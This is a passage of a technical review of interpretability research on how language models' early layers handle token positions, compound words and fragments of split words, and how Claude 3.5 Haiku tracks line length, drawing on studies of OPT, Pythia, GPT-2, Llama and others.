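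The clearest cases are in the smallest model, where ten neurons in the second layer switch on and off in regular bands of positions. Their patterns are nearly the same apart from a shift, and together they cover the whole text with no redundant neurons. They are the closest match in the OPT models to a feature family in vision, such as the ten curve detectors at different angles. The bands appear only late in training and are absent from larger models, whose positional neurons encode position less precisely.

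OPT models receive each token's position as part of their input, so positional neurons might just pass that information along. To check, Voita and colleagues trained a small model without this position input. The model still developed neurons that respond to position, for example by switching on only after a certain point, but none with regular bands.

### Reading several neurons together

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, far too many for each to have its own neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how models represent token sequences given this limit, using the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each compound, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that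 takes the activity of a few neurons as input, to distinguish the compound from other pairs that contain only one of its words.

Gurnee and colleagues found that, for each compound, many individual neurons separated it almost perfectly from pairs such as "social" plus another word. On a much wider range of text, though, each of these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responds to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search through 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 passages that activated this neuron most contained the fragment "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe", so a researcher who looked only at those passages would have called it a German neuron.

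Other neurons in the same layer resolve the ambiguity. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all respond to "social security". Each also responds to many other things, sometimes more strongly, but those things differ between neurons, so the sum of the three activations was almost always higher for "social security" than for anything else in the data. The researchers described this as the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

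A toy version with six neurons, A to F, shows how much this arrangement saves. Give each word pair its own set of three neurons. There are 20 ways to choose three neurons from six, so six neurons can represent 20 pairs, and each neuron takes part in ten of them. A neuron receives +1 if the previous token is the first word of one of its pairs, +1 if the current token is the second word of one, and a constant −1.5. It is therefore active only when both words are present. The table counts an active neuron as 1:

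| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | A + B + C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| social security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| prime factors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| high school | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| living room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| social factors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A later neuron that adds A, B and C and subtracts 2.5 is active only for "social security". The last row is a false combination, with the first word of one pair and the second word of another. Neurons A and B are active for it because they respond to both pairs, but C stays off, so the sum stays below 2.5. With 100 neurons instead of six, the same scheme could represent 161,700 pairs, although real neurons are noisy and would need wider margins.

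The scheme works because only one pair can end at any position. If "prime factors" (A, B, D) could occur at the same position as a pair that uses A, C and E, neurons A, B and C would all be active, and the model would detect "social security" where there was none. Gurnee and colleagues argue that word sequences suit superposition for this reason. By contrast, one patch of an image can easily contain several edges.

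The toy neurons need strong input weights and a negative constant, and both are common in the early layers of the Pythia models. When Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's input weights by its constant, the first quarter of the layers differed clearly from the rest. This is indirect evidence that early layers use more superposition than later ones. The probes are also correlational, so they show that the three neurons contain enough information to identify "social security", but not that any later layer adds up their outputs.

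### Where detokenization fits among the layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, put these early neurons into an account of the whole network. They propose that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join nearby tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens; severe damage when the first layer is missing |
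| Feature engineering | Build up features from the context | Probes become more accurate, while the prediction hardly improves |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Many neurons that promote particular tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Remove what is no longer useful | More neurons that suppress tokens than promote them |

Lad and colleagues began by deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, without retraining them. The altered models usually kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, which suggests that each layer does not depend strictly on the output of the layer before it.

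Lad and colleagues suggest that the residual stream accounts for much of this tolerance, because it lets information bypass any one layer. Earlier experiments on vision transformers, which also have a residual stream, gave similar results. The contrast between the side-by-side detectors in OPT and the chain of curve detectors in InceptionV1 may therefore be due more to network design than to the difference between text and images.

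Unlike with other layers, deleting or moving the first layer made the models' predictions nearly useless, with probability spread thinly over many tokens. This shows that the first layer matters, but it doesn't show that the layer joins tokens, because deleting a layer removes everything it does. In Pythia models, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token and cannot join it with others. Lad and colleagues accordingly treat the first layer as an extension of the embedding and place most of the joining just after it.

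Their own evidence for joining comes from attention. Heads in the early layers attend more to the previous five tokens than later heads do, and attention adds more to the residual stream, relative to the MLP, in the first few layers than in later ones. Both findings would be expected if the model assembles words from nearby fragments, but neither comes from tracing a particular word through the network.

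Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative. They say the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, several stages can run at once, and some kinds of token may follow a different path from the average. The models they studied are also small by current standards, with at most 6.9 billion parameters.

### How many neurons recur?

Gabor filters appear in nearly every network that learns from photographs. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models are as consistent. They used five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with different random starting weights but the same design and training data, which made similar neurons more likely. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and compared every neuron in the first copy with every neuron in the others.

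For neuron i, they found the most similar neuron in each other model m, measured by the correlation ρ between the two neurons' activities. They then subtracted the best match in a scrambled version of that model, in which each "neuron" is a random mixture of the real neurons in a layer:

$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m}-\max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{m}\Big)$$

The subtraction matters because, with tens of thousands of candidates, even a random mixture will somewhat resemble neuron i. A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixtures scores 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it scored above 0.5.

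Few neurons counted as universal. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons did, or about 1.3 per cent. The share was 1.26 per cent in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and 4.16 per cent in the small GPT-2. The small GPT-2 may have a higher share than the medium one because the share falls as models grow, but Gurnee and colleagues did not have enough models to tell.

The neurons that do recur are mostly easy to interpret, and many belong to a few families:

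- Single-token neurons are the most common and occur mainly in the first two layers. Some also register how the token is used, for example whether "on" is a whole word or part of a longer one. Gurnee and colleagues describe them as extending the embedding.
- Alphabet neurons respond to one letter, and more weakly to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 letters have a universal neuron.
- Position neurons are concentrated in the first three layers.
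- Previous-token neurons respond to the token before the current one, for example if it contains a comma. They are most common a little later, in the layers numbered 4 to 6 (counting from zero).
- Neurons for grammar, such as negation or plurals, are spread through the whole network, and others respond to topics such as medicine.

Voita and colleagues also found that token detectors and position neurons were the main types in OPT. These families therefore recur across models with different designs, even though most individual neurons have no counterpart in a second copy of the same model. The vision results are mostly about families too, since Olah and colleagues did not report what share of all neurons had a match when they compared curve detectors across networks. The figure of 1 to 5 per cent comes from a stricter test than any that the vision detectors passed, so comparing it directly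 with the near-universal Gabor filter would be unfair.

The figure also depends on the cut-off. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on five small GPT-2 models at three points in training. With a cut-off of 0.5, the universal share rose from 4.7 per cent a quarter of the way through training to 5.7 per cent at three quarters. At the later point, a cut-off of 0.4 would have given 11.3 per cent, and 0.6 would have given 2.4 per cent. More than 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at the next point measured.

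Nandan and colleagues then set the universal neurons' outputs to zero. This changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing the other neurons did, and the damage was greatest in the first layer. If that is right, the shared token-level neurons at the input are among the most important in the network. But they also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had very little effect, which is surprising because those neurons make up about 95 per cent of the total. It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that overlapping neurons in the early layers represent thousands of word pairs.

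### Comparing features instead of neurons

Superposition is a reason to expect few matching neurons even if two models detect exactly the same things. In the toy example, neurons B, D and F could represent "social security" just as well as neurons A, B and C. Training from other starting weights would probably make each neuron respond to a different mixture of pairs. No neuron would then have a counterpart in the other model, although both models would detect all 20 pairs. Comparing sparse autoencoder features is a fairer test of whether two models detect the same things than comparing neurons.

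In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues compared features across language models. According to *Semantic Convergence* (2025), they paired features by how similarly the features respond and found statistically significant alignment in almost every layer after the input. The alignment was strongest in the middle layers, whereas in vision networks the most reliable matches are at the start. Statistical significance here means only that the features match better than chance.

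Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so two trained on the same model can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one MLP in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Only 30 per cent of the features appeared in runs from different starting weights. A low match between two language models' features is therefore weak evidence that the models differ. Paulo and Belrose conclude that autoencoder features are a useful way to break up a model's activity, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

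In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 to find which features fail to reappear from one run to the next. They counted how often each feature had a close match in the other runs. About 52 per cent were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These features were more stable than Paulo and Belrose's, but the autoencoders were much smaller and the matching rule was different.

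Most of the unstable features respond to the surface form of text, such as fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. The word "substring" appears in 39 per cent of the automatically written descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. In GPT-2 and Google's Gemma-2, the share of unstable features generally falls in deeper layers, although some Pythia models do not follow this trend. Sparse autoencoders are therefore least repeatable for surface-form features, and often in early layers, which are the most relevant to a comparison with edge filters.

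Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features occupy much the same region of the network's activity in every run, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not pure noise. One possible explanation is that many features lie in one flat plane. Many different sets of directions can describe the points in that plane about equally well, so each autoencoder may settle on a different set. To test this explanation, the researchers planted 100 artificial features, 80 in general positions and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If real word-fragment features behave like the 20, two models could share the plane without sharing any individual feature in it.

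The stable features, at least, reflect something the language model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although automatic scoring still rated many of the features as interpretable. In the trained model, removing the stable features harmed predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

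Another way round the problem is to train one autoencoder on several models at once. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built a single dictionary of features for four models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The shared dictionary kept 96.6 per cent of the reconstruction quality of separate autoencoders. When features were selected separately for each model, a shared feature's activations in different models correlated 1.8 times as strongly as those of the best-matched features from separate autoencoders.

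Some of this agreement comes from the training, which rewards features that can reconstruct all four models. As a harder test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary after training and attached new models to it. Hunyuan-1.8B, from a developer outside the original four, did as well with the frozen features as with its own autoencoder. However, the models use the shared features somewhat differently. Each feature was scored on how it responds to text and how it affects the output, and these scores correlated at only about 0.5 between models.

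All of these features come from about 85 per cent of the way through each network, so they can't settle whether early detectors recur. Early layers would also be harder to compare across developers, because their tokenisers split words in different places. A neuron that joins "Trend" and "ing" would be useless in a model that receives "Trending" as one token. Ognev and colleagues avoided this difficulty by comparing the models only where all four tokenisers had reached the same place in the text. That works well for features of whole words and passages, but it skips many mid-word positions, where detokenization is still under way.

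## How do early layers put a word together from its fragments?

Neurons that respond to compound words and heads that attend to nearby tokens are only indirect evidence that early layers join fragments. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the joining directly: they changed one component of a network at a time and checked whether the network still joined the fragments into a word. They worked mainly on Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. They count layers from zero, so their Layer 1 is the second layer.

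### Measuring whether a word survives splitting

Busigin and Pinter used English words that Llama's tokeniser keeps whole, and split them artificially. The model normally receives "poor" as one token, but an experimenter can feed it "po" and "or" instead. The whole token then serves as a reference. If the model has rebuilt the word, its residual stream at the last fragment should resemble its residual stream for the whole token. Their measure of resemblance, canonicity, is the cosine similarity

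$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

where a is the residual stream at the last fragment and b is the stream at the whole token. It equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way. Busigin and Pinter took both vectors from Layer 30, the second-last layer, because the last layer reshapes the stream to predict the next token. The split "po|or" scores 0.91, so the model rebuilds "poor" well. The split "err|or" scores only 0.48.

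Canonicity also correlates with what the model predicts next. For the fifth of splits with the highest scores, the model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the lowest fifth. In many failures, the model treats the last fragment as the start of a new word. After "ad|vanced" it predicts continuations such as "technology", as it does after the whole word, but after "advance|d" it predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". After "show|n" its top prediction is "ights", as in "nights". Both failed splits fall at a grammatical boundary and "ad|vanced" doesn't, so the joining doesn't depend on grammar alone.

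### Pairs that share a fragment

Busigin and Pinter built two kinds of word pairs, with more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. Every pair matches a split that the model rebuilds well with one that it rebuilds badly. In the first kind, both words end in the same fragment, as in "po|or" and "err|or", so the difference must come from the first fragment. Only attention can bring information about that fragment to the position of the second. In the other kind, both words start with the same fragment, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Attention then has the same material to copy in both words, so the difference has to come from how the network processes the second fragment.

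They compared the members of each pair by activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another. They ran the model on "po|or", saved the output of one component at the position of "or", and inserted it at the same place while the model processed "err|or". The later layers then ran as usual. If the final state now resembles "poor", the copied activation carried information that the model uses to build that word. The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

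$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{bad}}}{s_{\text{good}}-s_{\text{bad}}}$$

Each s is a similarity to the whole-word form of the good split, here "poor". Patching the output of Layer 1 attention raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The good split itself scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53 per cent of the gap (0.25 of 0.47).

No other single component at any layer had as large an effect when the first fragment differed. Patching before Layer 1 had no effect because no information about the first fragment had arrived. The best MLP patch, at Layer 2, closed 28 per cent of the gap.

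When the two words in a pair shared their first fragment, patching Layer 1 attention closed only 1 per cent of the gap. The attention outputs in the two runs were nearly identical, so the patch had almost nothing to transfer. Patching the Layer 1 MLP closed 53 per cent. This patch also transfers information about the second fragment, which differs between the runs, so the result alone doesn't prove that the MLP combines the two fragments. But the Layer 0 MLP also processes the second fragment, and patching it had no comparable effect.

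Two controls support the interpretation. In the first, patching in activations from an unrelated word closed only 8 per cent of the gap for attention and 12 per cent for the MLP. In the second, Busigin and Pinter patched Layer 1 attention between ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which do not need to be fused into one word. This closed 6.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words, on a measure that suits both cases.

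The attention patch also raised the share of top predictions that matched those for the good split's whole word, from 3.5 to 27.6 per cent. An unaltered good split reaches 60.4 per cent, so Layer 1 attention accounts for a large part of how the model combines the fragments, but far from all of it.

### A weak signal from three heads

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the 32 heads in Layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 per cent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 per cent. Patching all three closed 39 per cent, well above the 24 per cent that the separate results add up to.

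A head scores an earlier position by matching the query vector at the current position against the key vector at the earlier one. A separate value vector holds the content that the head copies. Patching the values at the first fragment accounted for almost the whole effect, while patching the queries, keys or resulting weights changed very little. The heads therefore seem to attend to the first fragment in much the same way in both runs but copy different content from it.

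These heads' outputs point slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so the signal is weak but unlikely to be chance over thousands of words. Its strength predicts moderately well whether the model will rebuild the word (a rank correlation of 0.52).

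Attention can only add information about the first fragment to the stream, and a sum is not enough to identify a word. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind explained the difficulty with athletes' names. A model should connect "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" with basketball, but "Michael Duncan" need not play anything. If a component just adds a contribution from each name, its responses to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must add up to the same total as its responses to Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. It can't be high for the first two and low for the others. To test for more than addition, the researchers computed

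$$E(A,B)-E(A,\text{not }B)-E(\text{not }A,B)+E(\text{not }A,\text{not }B)$$

where E is the average response, A stands for the first name and B for the surname. The result is zero for any sum, and positive for a neuron that needs both names. Language models do this nonlinear step in their MLPs.

The Google DeepMind team found that five MLP layers took part in recalling an athlete's sport, and that cutting the connections between them harmed recall, so later layers rely on intermediate results from earlier ones. This is strong evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that many neurons work in parallel and each detect a set of full names directly, much like the toy neurons for "social security". Recalling a fact about a name is a bigger task than recognising "poor", though, so this doesn't show that every word needs five layers.

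### Does the MLP look words up?

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) proposed the same two steps earlier, in *From Tokens to Words*. In their account, attention gathers the fragments at the last position, and the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon", a store of known words much larger than the tokeniser's list. In Llama 2 7B, the last fragment attends unusually strongly to the fragment before it in the first two or three layers, and this attention then falls by up to 90 per cent.

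To test whether the model distinguishes real words from nonsense, Kaplan and colleagues shuffled the fragments of 10,000 words to make nonsense words. A simple classifier using the middle layers' residual stream at the last fragment could tell the two apart with 89 per cent accuracy. At the second-last fragment its accuracy was only 61 per cent, so the difference depends on the word being complete.

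The best evidence for retrieval came from removing MLP outputs. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eat|ing" and found the MLP outputs that most resembled the whole word's embedding. These outputs occurred in about 5 per cent of layers. Removing them cut the share of words the researchers could recover from the residual stream from 85 to 18 per cent, while removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect. When the model had to name the capitals of countries whose names had been split, removing these outputs reduced its accuracy from 88 to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when random ones were removed.

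Busigin and Pinter disagree that the MLP looks up a stored entry. They reason that the effect of a lookup should have a threshold. But when they multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP by factors between 0 and 4, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at the normal strength and then declined, with no step or plateau. They conclude that the MLP transforms its input continuously.

The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than they suggest, because the scaling happens after the MLP has computed its output. A vector fetched whole from a table would also have a gradual effect if someone added it at half strength. A sharper test would blend the attention signals for "po" and "err" and check whether the MLP's output changes gradually or switches from one word to the other. Smooth scaling is also compatible with the lexicon Kaplan and colleagues describe, which they call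 "soft" because it combines several vectors for each word and can store a word in more than one layer.

The two accounts also differ on depth. Kaplan and colleagues found that the MLPs begin to retrieve words around layers 3 and 4, whereas Busigin and Pinter found that deleting any one MLP's output after Layer 3 left canonicity above 0.93. They differ partly because patching shows when the stream holds enough information for later layers to finish the word, while decoding shows when the finished word is readable. The first few layers may identify the word before later ones bring the stream close to its embedding.

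### What happens to the fragments

Once the model has formed the word, it seems to discard the fragments. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on two Llama models to read the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a long word or a name, but not at other tokens. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes could no longer identify "Star" or even "Wars" itself.

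Feucht and colleagues turned this pattern into a score for any sequence of n tokens, from position p to position q:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0)+\sum_{t=p}^{q}\sum_{i=-2}^{-1}\pm\,\delta(t,i)\Big)$$

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that probes reading the stream at position t assign to the correct token at position t + i. The sign is plus if that token is in the sequence and minus if it is outside. A sequence scores highly if the model loses information about the tokens inside it but keeps information about the ones before it.

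In 500 Wikipedia articles, the score picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, of which 45 per cent were words or names, but it missed more than 98 per cent of all multi-token words. For Llama 3 8B, whose tokeniser has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5 per cent of the sequences were words or names. Erasure does occur on average, but these results show that it is a poor way to list the words a model has learned.

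The term "erasure" is also slightly misleading, because the model can still recover the spelling. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector at a word's last fragment into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from the best layers, the model reproduced all the fragments 64 per cent of the time. These vectors still contained information about the fragments, but in a form that Feucht and colleagues' probes did not decode.

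### Longer words and relays

Words with more fragments take more layers to put together, but each extra fragment soon adds fewer layers. Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last fragment, one layer at a time, in words whose first fragment differed. For two-fragment words, the patch closed 80 per cent of the gap by Layer 2. It reached that level by Layer 5 for three fragments and by Layer 6 for six. When the middle fragment of three differed instead of the first, it did so by Layer 3, so the number of layers also depends on how far the information has to travel.

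Some information about a word's first fragment travels along the word in stages. Busigin and Pinter used pairs such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion", and replaced the residual stream at the middle fragments of one word with the stream from the other. The middle fragments are identical in the two words, so if the replacement harms the result, those positions must have been holding information about the first fragment. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, starting about one layer later for each step along the word.

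Corrupting all the middle positions at once reduced canonicity by 9 per cent in three-fragment words and 21 per cent in five-fragment words. In five-fragment words, the joint loss was 1.6 times the sum of the losses from corrupting each position separately, which suggests that the middle positions are partly redundant. The losses were modest, which suggests that the last position gets much of its information directly from the first fragment.

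### How position encoding affects depth

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and MLPs in twelve models, but at very different depths. The table gives the first layer, counting from zero, at which patching the stream at the last fragment closed at least 80 per cent of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | Two fragments | Four fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
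| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M, 1B and 6.9B | Rotary | 16 to 32 | 3 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter report that models with rotary position encoding take 1 to 5 layers to put a word together, while those with learned absolute positions take 5 to 10. The twelve models don't split this way by size or tokeniser. For example, GPT-J and OPT 6.7B are similar in size and use the same tokeniser, but GPT-J needs only Layer 1, while OPT 6.7B needs Layer 10.

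A model with learned absolute positions has a separate vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding. Rotary encoding instead rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position, so the match between them depends on how far apart the tokens are. A head can therefore use the same weights to pick out the previous token anywhere in the text. ALiBi, the method used in BLOOM, lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens.

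Busigin and Pinter suggest that an attention head with rotary position encoding can find the previous fragment in one step, while a model with learned positions needs several layers to work out which positions are adjacent. They have not tested this explanation. Training two models that differ only in their position encoding would test it directly.

Work on the weights of GPT-2 complicates the explanation. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied the first attention layer of the smallest GPT-2 without running any text through it. They wrote the score that a head gives to an earlier position j from the current position i as

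$$s_{ij}=\frac{(e_i+p_i)\,W\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_i\sigma_j}+\frac{b\,(e_j+p_j)^{\top}}{\sigma_j}$$

where e is a token's embedding, p is the vector for its position, W and b come from the head's weights, and σ is a scaling factor from the normalisation step. Multiplying this out gives six terms, which separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of their positions.

The term with both embeddings, e_i W e_j, measures how strongly one token attracts attention from another. For the fragment "iens", head 7 scores " sap" (as in "sapiens") highest of 50,257 tokens and "Al" (as in "Aliens") second. Kamoda and colleagues checked whether each head's scores are higher for pairs that are common in web text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while head 1 averaged 0.40 because it mostly attends to copies of the current token.

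Two of the position terms together concentrate the head's attention on the nearest tokens. One rises steadily towards the current position, and the other rises and falls in waves. GPT-2 therefore has a rough preference for nearby tokens in its first layer, even though its position embeddings are learned. Busigin and Pinter's explanation could still be right, since picking out exactly the previous token takes more precision, but the delay can't come from a complete lack of information about distance.

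The weights of one attention layer leave much of the process unexplained. In GPT-2 Large, Busigin and Pinter closed only 2.3 per cent of the gap by patching the stream after Layer 1, so a head that attends to the right partner early on has not yet built the word. Kamoda and colleagues' scores also describe which tokens a head attends to, whereas in Llama good and bad splits differed in the values the heads copied. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that the scores cannot explain how the model avoids joining neighbouring tokens that are already whole words.

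### Predicting a failure

In Llama, the stream after Layer 2 already indicates whether the model will rebuild a word. Busigin and Pinter averaged the stream separately over the fifths of splits with the highest and lowest canonicity, and took the direction between the two averages. They scored each new split by how far its stream lies along this direction. For isolated words, a successful split outscored a failed one with probability 0.94, where chance is 0.5. A probe that they fitted and tested on words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction from isolated words reached 0.91 on new words in sentences.

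Results for isolated words in the other models ranged from 0.76 to 0.94. Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag failures before a model finishes writing. It would probably do worse in practice, because they left out the middle 60 per cent of splits, which are the hardest to classify. They never put splits of the same word in both the training and test sets, but different words can end in the same fragment, so some of the probe's success may come from recognising final fragments that usually fail, such as a lone "d" or "n".

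### Words without a token of their own

The main limitation of these experiments is that Busigin and Pinter tested only words that have their own token, which the canonicity measure needs as a reference. The results therefore leave out most rare words, technical terms and names, which models normally have to assemble from fragments. The artificial splits are also unusual input, since the tokeniser would normally keep those words whole. Because the reference comes from the model itself, a model that represented a split word in another usable form would count as failing.

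Other experiments cover naturally split words in less detail. Kaplan and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B could repeat 77.4 per cent of them from the vector at the last fragment in at least one layer. It couldn't repeat the rest from any layer, so the inner lexicon may not contain them. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used the same method in languages from English to Gujarati and often found partial words before whole ones. For example, when the tokeniser split "Layla" into "L|ay|la", the model could repeat "Lay" from the second fragment at the first layer and "Layla" from the third fragment at the fifth. This fits the relays in artificially split words, although reading a partial word from the stream doesn't prove that the model uses it.

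In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split whole questions into single characters to test whether models use the words they rebuild. When they blocked attention between the characters of each original token in the first five layers, fewer tokens became recoverable in all three models they tried. When they removed the direction for each recovered token from the residual stream, starting in the early layers, the models answered fewer questions correctly.

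But recovery only partly explains how models cope with split text. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5 7B recovered at most 54 per cent of the original tokens and lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama 3.2 3B recovered 70 per cent and lost 35.8 points. This may be partly because Llama recovers most of its tokens in later layers, where removing them hardly affects its answers.

### Joining fragments and joining edges

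Like the curve circuits in InceptionV1, these early layers combine neighbouring parts into something larger and can pass along partial results. The parts of a curve are related by geometry, so each short edge along the arc is partial evidence for the whole curve, and rotating the weights for one angle gives the weights for the next.

Word fragments usually aren't partial evidence for the meaning of the word they form. "Po", for example, does not suggest poverty. Feucht and colleagues cite "patrolling", which Llama's tokeniser splits into "pat" and "rolling", neither of which contributes its meaning to the word. There is also no rule for deriving how to combine "err|or" from how to combine "po|or", so the model has to learn most pairings one at a time, apart from regular cases such as "eat|ing". Researchers who know which heads and MLPs assemble "poor" therefore can't use that to predict what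 the same components will do with another pair of fragments.

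## How does a language model sense where it is on a line of text?

Joining fragments recovers a text's words but not its layout, which the tokens don't record. Source code, emails and court rulings often keep every line within a fixed width. A model that predicts the next token in such a text also has to predict where each line ends, because a line break is itself a token, called a newline. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, by Gurnee and colleagues, traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this and describes the closest known parallel to sensory processing in a language model.

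### A line with a 50-character limit

In the paper's main example, the text wraps at 50 characters. The unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", is 42 characters long, and the obvious next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and that word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should predict a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, bringing the line to only 46 characters.

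The line-length limit isn't in the text, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53. The limit is therefore between 49 and 52, and the second line doesn't narrow the range. "Aluminum" would fit if the limit were 51 or 52, so a newline is likely but not certain, and the model gives it a probability of 0.79.

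| What the model works out | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Length of the latest token, " called" | 7 |
| Characters since the last newline | 42 |
| Width of the lines | About 50 |
| Characters remaining | 8 |
| Length of the next word, with its space | 9 |
| Does the word fit? | No, because 8 − 9 is negative |

For broader tests, Gurnee and colleagues stripped the newlines from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. To find the features involved, the researchers used a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once.

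### Adding up token lengths

The model never receives letters, but its embeddings contain information about each token's length. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of tokens of each length, from 1 to 14 characters, and the averages formed a rough circle with a wobble. The first layer (Layer 0) also has overlapping features for short, medium and long words.

An attention head can't add up token lengths directly, because its attention weights sum to one and so produce an average. The counting heads in Layer 0 instead use the last newline as a reference point. For a certain number of tokens at the start of a line, a head attends only to the newline. After that, it spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. The share of attention on the newline therefore indicates roughly how far along the line the current token is.

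Tokens average about four characters. A head that attends only to the newline contributes an estimate of 4s characters, and a head that no longer attends to it contributes 4(s + r). With s = 4 and r = 8, values close to those of one real head, the two estimates are 16 and 48. The head also adjusts its estimate if the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

Each head gives only a coarse estimate of the character count, but the heads' outputs change at different points along the line. Together, five heads in Layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97, partly because the heads in Layer 1 can refine the estimate from Layer 0. Attention affects the count four times as much as the MLPs do. It can compute most of the count because a character count is a sum, whereas the model needs the MLPs to assemble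 a word because a sum of fragments can't identify the word.

### Ten features for 150 counts

In Layers 1 and 2, Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to the number of characters since the last newline. Each feature's activation rises and falls smoothly over a limited range of counts, and the ranges are wider for features that respond further along the line. Two features were active at the word "called", where the count was 42. One responds to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other to roughly 45 to 65. These ranges are approximate, so the second feature can be active slightly below 45. The features reset at every newline, unlike the positional neurons in OPT, which respond to a token's position in the whole text.

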